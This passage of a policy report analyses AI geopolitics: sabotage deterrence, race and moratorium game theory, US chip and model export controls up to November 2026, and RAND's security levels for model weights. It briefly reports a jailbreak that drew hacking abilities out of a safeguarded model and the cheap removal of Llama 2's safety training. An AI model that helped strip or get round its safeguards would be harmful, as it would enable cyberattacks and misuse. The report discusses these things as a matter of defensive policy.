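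In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates probabilities for the two-player case. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all of this happens. These are one analyst's guesses, and the last two affect each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response.

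### Why Russia might attack before China does

Delaney writes about China for simplicity but notes that Russia may have more reason to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. China can copy American methods, steal weights or build its own models a few months later, and if the gap stays small it never has to choose between war and submission. Russia has no frontier developer that could catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

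Russia also has less to lose from retaliation in kind. The United States could answer Chinese sabotage by attacking Chinese data centres, which would set back a programme that Beijing values. Russia has few comparable targets. Washington would have to hit something else, such as a military base or the electricity grid, and the retaliation would be harder to keep limited.

These are good reasons to watch Russia, but they do not make an attack likely. Russia has thousands of warheads as well as submarines, so it is more likely than most countries to keep its nuclear deterrent and can wait longer before acting. It can also hope that China keeps up with the United States and shares enough technology to protect it. Delaney's main argument against Chinese sabotage, fear of escalation between nuclear powers, also applies to Russia.

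A third player also makes it harder for a threat to work. With only the United States and China involved, each can offer to slow down if the other does, and Delaney thinks this would help Washington to back down. Russia cannot make that offer because it has no frontier programme to slow. If American developers stopped because of a Russian threat alone, they would hand the lead to China. Washington therefore has less reason to give in to Russia, and Delaney's 60 percent estimate for Washington backing down looks too high for a Russian threat. Russia might still attack to gain time, even if it did not expect to change American policy.

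More suspects also make an anonymous attack safer for the attacker. If software errors ruin a training run in Texas, investigators who consider only China may blame the wrong government, while those who consider several countries may never be sure enough to blame any. Hendrycks and Khoja treat anonymity as harmless to MAIM because the fear of sabotage deters a country no matter who the saboteur is. But anonymity is a serious problem for the victim, which can deter saboteurs only if they expect it to identify them.

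### How likely is an attack when many states could make one?

Two simple models produce opposite results. All the inputs below are invented, so the calculations show only how the number of states affects the outcome.

In the first model, each state decides independently. Suppose that the main rival has a 10 percent chance of attacking the leader's AI projects in a given year, and that ten weaker states have a 2 percent chance each. The rival holds back with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.98. The chance that all eleven hold back is the product of these, so the chance of at least one attack is:

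$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.98^{10} \approx 0.26$$

A planner who considered only the rival would expect an attack about one year in ten, while the true figure would be about one in four. The chance that at least one of the ten weaker states attacks in a given year is 18 percent, nearly twice the rival's. Their combined chance would match the rival's even if each state's were only a little more than 1 percent. Over five years, the chance of at least one attack rises to 78 percent, compared with 41 percent for the rival alone.

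Independence is a strong assumption, though. If the ten weaker states all reacted to the same event, such as a regional war, and attacked together or not at all, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 12 percent. The expected number of attacks would be the same, but they would all come at once.

The second model is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Everyone in a group wants something done, one volunteer is enough, and each member would prefer that somebody else did it. Suppose *n* states would each gain *b* if any of them stopped the leader's project, and a state loses *c* by acting, where *c* is smaller than *b*. A state that acts is certain to get *b* − *c*, while a state that waits gets *b* only if at least one of the others acts.

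If all the states behave alike, each acts with some probability *p*. Acting and waiting must then be equally good, because otherwise every state would choose the better one. The chance that none of the other *n* − 1 states acts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, so:

$$b - c = b\left[1 - (1-p)^{n-1}\right], \quad \text{which gives} \quad (1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{c}{b}$$

From this follows the chance that at least one of the *n* states acts:

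$$1 - (1-p)^n = 1 - \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

If the cost of acting is half the benefit, two states each act with probability 50 percent, and the chance that anyone acts is 75 percent. With ten states, each acts with a probability of about 7 percent, and the chance that anyone acts falls to about 54 percent. That chance keeps falling as more states join, but stays above 50 percent. A higher cost lowers all these figures. If the cost is 90 percent of the benefit, the chance that anyone acts is 19 percent with two states and 11 percent with ten.

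The 26 percent in the first model is a yearly chance and the 54 percent in the second applies to a single crisis, so the two should not be compared directly. The important difference is that extra states make an attack more likely in the first model and less likely in the second.

The first model fits states that would gain only by acting themselves, and each additional state of this kind adds to the danger. Iran struck Amazon's data centres to retaliate for American bombing, and a Russian attack would not have served that purpose. North Korea profits from a theft only if its own hackers get the money. An ally that restricts supplies over a political quarrel, as Japan appears to have done to South Korea in 2019, wants a concession for itself.

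The volunteer's dilemma fits preventive sabotage better. If an American superintelligence would threaten the nuclear forces of China, Russia and North Korea together, any one of them could remove the danger for all three, but only the attacker would face American retaliation. China has the strongest reason to wait, because it might catch up anyway. Middle powers that want a slower race might also privately welcome sabotage they would never carry out. A supply embargo fits neither model, because it usually needs several suppliers, and each is more willing to join if the others do.

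Real states differ, whereas the volunteer's dilemma calculation assumes they are identical. The game also has outcomes in which one particular state always acts and the rest never do, and these become more plausible if everyone can see which state is most desperate. If Russia cannot compete, it is the obvious candidate to be the one that acts. Chinese restraint would then be weak evidence that the leader is safe, because Beijing might be waiting for Moscow to act.

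The broad model's arithmetic therefore applies best to theft, retaliation and supply disputes. For preventive sabotage, a planner learns more by asking which state would act first than by counting the states that fear American AI.

### Does mutual restraint survive more players?

Attacks would be less tempting if the leading countries agreed not to build superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States and China could reach such an agreement. They accept racing supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. On those assumptions, they see much the same dangers in a race as Rendall and colleagues do: war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because rivals would keep up if their spies got in and would have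 more reason to attack if their spies failed.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Their example gives both states 10 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two payoffs if one reads it in the usual order, but only this version fits their argument.)

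A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* expects 10*q* points from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better if *q* is more than one-ninth. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even with imperfect inspections. They also expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that outsiders could recognise without learning much about the rest of a country's military or economy.

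RAND's two-player model shows when this reasoning fails. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let *A* be the value of getting AGI first, *B* the value of getting it second, and *c* the shared cost of the dangers that come from rushing. If *x* is the chance that a cautious country beats one that rushes, the race is a prisoner's dilemma whenever:

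$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left side is what a country expects to gain by rushing while the other is cautious. If *c* is larger, mutual caution and mutual rushing both become stable, and the two countries still need a way to assure each other. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion therefore depends on governments believing that the shared danger outweighs the prize. Abraham and colleagues think present incentives still favour rushing.

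In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how harmful a disaster must be for states to pause. Each of two states can race, with a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, or pause and be safe. They measure the harm from a disaster relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, their formulas make racing the only stable outcome when the harm is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

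They also describe an unequal case in which the leader would pause, but the state behind races because it sees its only chance to win. With more followers, more states would face that temptation.

Roussel and his co-authors conclude that a moratorium could be in each state's own interest, although there currently seems to be little room for one. They think governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several governments began setting up in 2023. The polls are better evidence than the official actions, because most of those came before the Trump administration declared a race for global dominance in July 2025.

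They expect extra players to leave less room for a moratorium, but they rely on Armstrong and his co-authors for this rather than calculating it. The table extends both two-player results to more players, using the same payoffs and formulas. The calculation for Katzke and Futerman's game assumes that one racer is enough to spoil restraint and that each state judges every other state separately. The calculation for the moratorium model assumes that the players are equally capable and that racing improves a state's odds against each rival as much as it does in the two-player model.

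| Number of players | Least trust that each must have in every other player | Lowest cost of disaster at which a joint pause is stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 33% | 2.5 |
| 5 | 58% | 3.1 |
| 10 | 78% | 3.7 |

Both results still hold with more than two players, but their conditions become much harder to meet. Adding a third state makes the biggest difference, because it triples the trust required. Only states that could build superintelligence count as players here. At present those are the United States and China, so the two-player figures apply unless a third country or an allied project reaches the frontier. A pause between the two leaders would also remove much of Russia's reason for sabotage, if Moscow believed the pause was real.

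Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that if every country would suffer a disaster regardless of who caused it, a larger disaster makes the race worse for humanity without giving any country a reason to wait. The harm is the same for the country that deploys first and the country that comes second, so only the prize for being first affects a government's choice between the two.

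Tan and Roussel reach different conclusions mainly because they study different moments. In the moratorium model, a state that pauses can reduce the chance of a disaster. Tan considers countries already deep in a race, each expecting the other to deploy if it holds back. More players make this situation more likely, because a state that holds back must then believe every other contender will too. This favours agreeing early, while there are few contenders.

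In both models, a smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. Tan recommends sharing the winner's gains and making developers liable for the harm they cause. In the moratorium model, if the loser of a two-player race kept 30 percent of the benefits instead of nothing, the minimum disaster cost at which a joint pause is stable would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. Davidson's proposal to guarantee middle powers access to American AI would also help, since a country that expects a fair share has less reason to enter the race or sabotage it. But the United States is least willing to promise anything to Russia, Iran and North Korea, the countries most likely to attack.

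## Who should be denied chips and models?

Export rules show most clearly how American officials have changed their view of the adversary, because each rule must specify who needs a licence. China has been the main target since 2022, but the US government has changed its treatment of other countries several times. In January 2025 it planned to ration chips for most of the world. In June 2026 it briefly barred all foreigners from two American models, and in November 2026 it returned its focus to Chinese companies and the countries where they get chips.

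Critics predicted that these measures would reduce sales, anger allies and push customers toward Chinese suppliers. Some of this has happened, mostly in China, but much of the rest is still a forecast.

### Chip controls on China since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes American export rules, began requiring licences to send advanced AI chips and certain chipmaking machines to China. A later rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), restates the concern that China could use the chips to modernise its armed forces, design weapons of mass destruction and monitor its own people. The assumed adversary was a single government with military aims, and most buyers elsewhere needed no licence.

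Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 whose slower links between chips kept it under the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restricted the H800 too. BIS also extended the controls to more countries, including the United Arab Emirates, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In December 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to the controls.

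BIS now measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800, or lower for very compact chips.

Export controls have limited Chinese computing power without stopping Chinese progress. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, reports that DeepSeek called its limited access to chips a significant obstacle. It also reports that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, had doubled the share of AI chips from one production line that were usable to 40 percent in about a year, using older machines.

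Some of the gaps came from the United States and its allies. The press reported the planned memory controls six months before they took effect, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. As of early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands restricted spare parts and upgrades for chipmaking machines but still let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories. The companies argued that if they stopped, Chinese engineers would take over the work. Even a policy aimed only at China therefore depended on what the Japanese and Dutch governments would accept.

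In January 2026, the Trump administration loosened the controls. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, having previously refused almost all of them. The seller must show that the sale will not make American customers wait longer, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. China may receive at most half as many of each chip as American customers do.

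China remained the rival, but the aim was now to keep it behind rather than to keep such chips out of the country altogether. BIS still normally refuses the same chips to Chinese companies' branches abroad, so a Chinese firm may find it easier to get an H200 in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. BIS was worried that chips and model weights would leak. Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and a thief who obtained model weights could immediately send copies anywhere. BIS saw some risk even in allied countries with good export controls. It also feared that advanced models would help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, whether or not China was involved.

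But BIS also thought that American companies needed to build data centres abroad and that foreign users would find valuable applications that Americans might miss. It therefore required a licence for advanced chips everywhere, then exempted some countries and capped sales to others. Commentators called the resulting groups tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the number of capped countries at about 120.

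| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No cap, provided that buyers certify they will follow certain conditions |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the Emirates | About 50,000 H100s' worth per country for 2025 to 2027; twice that if the government gave security assurances |
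| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, plus Macau | Almost certain refusal |

Poland, for example, was a second-tier country, and the caps gave it a national allowance of 790 million TPP for the three years. Harithas (2025) estimates in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS paper, that this would have covered about $1.25 billion of H100s. A Polish university could have bought up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these would not have counted against the allowance.

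A Polish cloud company that needed more chips could have applied for approved status. If it had met strict security conditions, it could have installed about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, with the limit rising to 320,000 in 2027. BIS chose these figures to keep approved companies' clusters about twelve months behind those needed for the most advanced models.

Microsoft could have sought a different status that would have let it build in Poland without using the Polish allowance. But it would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least three-quarters across the United States and the first-tier countries. It could have placed no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country.

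BIS also created a licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted models whose developers publish their weights, and it put no new limits on using American models over the internet.

The rule covered most of the world, but it only partly fit the broad model. BIS treated Poland and Switzerland mainly as places from which chips or weights could reach China, and did not suggest that either country wanted to harm the United States. The concern about amateurs making weapons did fit the broad model. So did the 7 percent limit, whatever BIS intended, because it restricted how much an American company could lose in one country, whether to thieves, a hostile government or Iranian drones.

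### Objections to the tiers

Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier. Goujon and colleagues objected that this split the EU's internal market, and two European commissioners said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy, yet they were in the same tier as Yemen. Harithas suggests that Washington may have doubted their ability to enforce export rules. A second-tier country could double its allowance by cooperating but had no established way to move up to the first.

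Harithas also argues that the caps were tighter than they looked, because an allowance worth 50,000 H100s would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. That drop is partly misleading, since the 13,000 chips would do the same amount of work. The larger problem for Poland was that the allowance was fixed while the computing power used for leading AI models kept growing. By Stanford HAI's estimate of world capacity in 2026, 50,000 H100s would have been about 0.3 percent of the total.

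Harithas worried most that capped countries would gradually drift away from the United States. Together they might build a modest AI industry on open models, many of them Chinese, that would give them enough independence without matching American technology. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) similarly warned that the rule would divide the world into two classes and could backfire. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) instead called the rule essential for competing with China and stopping smugglers, and asked the Trump administration to strengthen it.

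The administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

The caps therefore never stopped a shipment, and nobody can measure the drift that Harithas predicted. But the withdrawal caused confusion. BIS promised a replacement but took eighteen months to repeal the old rule formally. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes companies' uncertainty about which earlier controls still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, had to confirm that exporters still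 needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China, as they had since November 2023.

Meanwhile, the United States made deals with individual countries. The Emirates, a second-tier country under the Biden rule, did especially well. In July 2026, BIS (2026) moved it into a more trusted group and gave its government and approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence. The Emirates had agreed to cut its AI ties with China, so a country's standing with the United States still depended largely on its relations with China.

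### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had safeguards to block Mythos's powerful hacking abilities, and Anthropic had released Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide, including to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its less powerful models kept working.

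Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to make a model ignore its safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that the information came from an Amazon researcher and reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The concern was that hackers could use Fable to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Anthropic believed the jailbreak worked in only one specific case and that the same method could draw similar abilities out of models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

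The order's legal basis was new. Lutnick relied partly on a regulation that protects against military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown, a law firm, found no precedent for using it against every foreigner. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, provided that the foreigners did not receive the software or its source code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the agency lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

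Allied countries lost access along with everyone else. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to turn off the models a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for the EU to have AI under its own control. The shutdown was still in force on 17 June, when Trump and Lutnick were at the G7 summit in Évian, France, with the leaders of six allied countries whose citizens the order had barred.

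Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June, allowing a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Fable remained unavailable to everyone. Anthropic described the partners it could now supply as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. By that description, a French engineer at an American power company could use Mythos, but the French government could not.

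On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was due to return worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

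### Why did Washington issue the order?

The government cited national security, and Anthropic at first called the order a misunderstanding. Others suspected a political motive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose; it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, and several of Trump's technology advisers had publicly attacked the company.

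Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of security policy. He found it absurd that an administration willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep the British from using American models. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic's publicity instead. He thought the government had simply believed the company's description of Mythos as too dangerous for general release.

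The security explanation fits the timing better. The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had no obvious reason to help the administration punish the company. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not their only concern.

The political explanation fits the severity of the order better. The government sent OpenAI a request about a model it had not yet fully released, but gave Anthropic a binding order that forced it to withdraw a model already in use. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government also left a similar danger on the market. Officials may well have reacted to a real flaw and then been harsher with a company they disliked, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

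Nationality was a poor guide to who was dangerous. Lutnick's order applied equally to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic and a Russian intelligence officer, but not to an American criminal with the same jailbreak. Anthropic could have enforced the ban only against people who declared themselves foreign, so it would also have missed North Korean hackers who open accounts under false names.

The order covered even more countries than the Diffusion Rule, but it was not a good example of the broad model, which requires planners to ask who has the means and motive to do harm. It may have prevented some attacks while the AI models were off, but nobody has shown that it did, and hackers still had other AI models to use.

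### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The chip controls had left Chinese companies a legal way to use chips they could not import. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. A Chinese developer could therefore rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them from Beijing.

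Smuggling drew more attention to the region in November 2026, when reports accused Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, of passing more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

Days later, BIS (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November, to bring remote access into line with the limits on physical shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the data centres as being in embargoed countries.

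"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, far fewer than in the clusters that train frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

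BIS also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Commerce Department sees an unusually high risk that chips will be diverted. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or further licence rules.

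In the same document, BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Poland and Switzerland no longer face a cap on chips. China is once again the main adversary, and the five countries matter mostly because chips may pass through them. The new rule may slow Chinese developers who depend on rented chips, but it does little to stop hackers in North Korea or Iran, who can run a free model on far fewer than 760 H100s.

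The first responses from Southeast Asia were cooperative. According to Ang, Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around foreign laws. Thailand promised to look more closely at data centres, and Malaysia was already checking whether imported chips had since left the country. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided a Megaspeed subsidiary's office in an inquiry requested by the FBI and found server racks with no AI chips in them. These governments want to keep their access to American chips, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they think the rule is fair.

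### What have the measures cost?

| Measure | Documented costs | Predicted costs |
|---|---|---|
| China chip controls | Billions of dollars in lost Nvidia sales; a larger market share for Chinese chipmakers | Chinese chipmakers that can compete with Nvidia in other countries |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Protests from allies and companies; a year of legal confusion | A gradual move by capped countries to open or Chinese technology |
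| June 2026 order | Almost three weeks without Fable for all its users; a lawsuit; European complaints | Chinese-born researchers leaving American laboratories; investors losing confidence in American AI companies |
| November 2026 rule | Extra checks and paperwork for data centres and their suppliers | Southeast Asian operators losing business to American rivals or buying Chinese chips |

Lost sales are the easiest cost to document. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, mainly for chips it could no longer sell, and said it had also lost $2.5 billion in sales.

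Chinese firms held 41 percent of their home market in 2025, a more lasting loss for Nvidia, though the controls did not cause all of it. Beijing had promoted domestic chips for years before 2022 and would probably have continued anyway. The controls made those efforts more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who could not buy Nvidia's best products.

The loss of trust is harder to measure. Allies complained about the Diffusion Rule and the June order, but complaints are weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if a government or large company changed suppliers and gave one of these measures as its reason. Higher European spending on AI would not by itself show a loss of trust, because European governments were already paying for their own AI infrastructure before June 2026. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the day after the order that Chinese-born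 researchers would leave, but this was speculation at that point.

Whether customers leave depends on what they can use instead. Nvidia's chips are hard to replace at present because Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Chinese companies need most of it. A country that cannot get enough Nvidia chips may resent Washington but still have no other supplier for several years.

Models are much easier to replace. Free Chinese models are not far behind American ones, so a company that lost Fable on a Friday could have had a substitute running by Monday. It would also have reason to keep the substitute ready, since Lutnick kept the power to shut off access again. A ban on models is therefore likely to drive away foreign customers faster than a cap on chips would. It also provides less protection while the gap between American and Chinese models is small, because hackers can download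 the same substitutes. If American models moved years ahead, a ban would keep more dangerous abilities away from attackers, but allies would also lose access to models they could not replace.

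## How strongly must models and data centres be protected?

Export rules limit what the leader shares with other countries, but they don't prevent the theft of a model's weights. How much protection the weights need depends on who is likely to try to steal them. Keeping them from China would take a level of security that no AI company is known to have reached, while a lower level might stop most other states.

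### Five classes of attacker

Most discussion of the problem uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. With advice from about thirty experts, they defined five classes of attacker, listed 38 ways to steal weights and estimated which classes could carry out each one. For each class, they then set a security level (SL) that would probably stop an attacker of that class.

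| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security products, used properly |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on guarded servers; security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
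| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection; eight layers |

The classes describe operations rather than countries, and a leading cyber power can run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind in a year but only a handful of the SL5 kind. Each SL5 operation could involve 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND cites a report, based on a defector's account from 2015, that implies North Korea spent $400 million to $800 million on all its cyber operations. A single $1 billion operation would use up much of that budget for years.

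Each class of attacker has all the abilities of the classes below it, so the scale treats the strongest attacker as a bounding threat. This is mostly reasonable for theft. But in 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", so a planner also has to consider what the lower levels can do.

RAND's upper security levels are also less certain than the lower ones. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

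A company's choice of adversary can determine the level of security it aims for. Under an earlier safety policy, Anthropic required stronger protection once a model could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It chose to protect against thieves who did not work for a government. A planner worried about China, or even North Korea, would have asked for stronger protection.

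### What level have companies reached?

In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, formerly of Anthropic's security team, guessed that most AI laboratories were between SL2 and SL3. By mid-2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the frontier companies were broadly at SL3 and had introduced a few SL4 measures. Anthropic, for example, allowed only approved programs to run and limited how quickly data could leave its network.

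Both assessments come from outsiders, and companies publish few details of their security because these would help attackers. Even a rating of SL3 may be too high. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the company itself.

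Anthropic's public safety roadmap shows how far off the higher levels are. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had postponed the matching physical security. It aims to finish most of a broader hardening programme by July 2027. In the same roadmap, Anthropic says that AI might be able to replace large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027, so the models most worth stealing could exist before the defences are ready.

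### Is partial security worth having?

Ladish thought that SL4 could keep out weaker state hackers, and even the best ones if the company were only "number 400 on their priority list". A leading AI company probably ranks much higher on China's list. A planner who considers only China may therefore see little value in SL4, but one who also worries about Iran and North Korea has good reason to want it.

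SL4 also has some value against China, because it would force Chinese intelligence to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal what a routine operation could otherwise take.

The main objection is that the thief can share what it steals. Weights are only a file, so if China takes them, it can give them to Russia or Iran, and all the effort spent on keeping those countries out is wasted. How much this matters depends on how likely China is to share. Suppose that China steals a certain model with probability *c* and passes it on with probability *r*, and that each of five weaker states steals it with probability *w*. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one weaker state gets the model is:

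$$1 - (1-w)^5(1-cr)$$

The table uses invented figures. At SL3, China succeeds 60 percent of the time and each weaker state 20 percent. At SL4, these rates fall to 50 percent and 2 percent.

| Chance that China passes on a stolen model | Weaker state gets it, SL3 | Weaker state gets it, SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 10% |
| 10% | 69% | 14% |
| 50% | 77% | 32% |
| 100% | 87% | 55% |

On these figures, SL4 always helps, but much less if China freely shares a stolen model. China has reasons not to share it. It would lose an advantage over the recipients, they could use the model against Chinese targets, and Washington would be more likely to discover the theft. Ladish's example of the F-35 fighter fits this, since China used the stolen designs to build its own aircraft.

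The model could still spread even if China did not deliberately share it. Another country might steal it from the Chinese, who may guard it less well than the original developer did. Chinese laboratories also give away most of their leading models, and could use a stolen one to improve the next free release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes a similar danger from distillation, in which a copied model may lack the original's safeguards and anyone can use it after an open release. Getting the model by these routes would take longer than stealing it directly from the developer, so partial security may delay weaker states even when it cannot keep them out for good.

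### Who would want stolen weights?

*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post by Banerjee, argues that the most valuable target is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, for example by a factor of five. A country that was behind could steal the model, use it in its own laboratories and perhaps overtake the leader. China is the only rival with enough chips and researchers to benefit much from such a theft.

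Other states would want a stolen model for other work, such as surveillance, hacking or weapons research. They could strip out its safeguards and use it without the developer watching. Ladish's group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2, a free model, for a few hundred dollars. There is already demand for such uses. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic shut those operations down, but it could not shut down a stolen copy running on someone else's computers.

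A state needs far less compute to run a stolen model than to train one. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, a hacking unit could process a billion tokens a day for under $2 million a year. It would also need enough chips to hold the model, but a two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 25 H100s, compared with the hundreds of thousands of chips in the largest data centres. Newer models may need more chips, especially for long tasks, but North Korea could probably run one for a few important projects.

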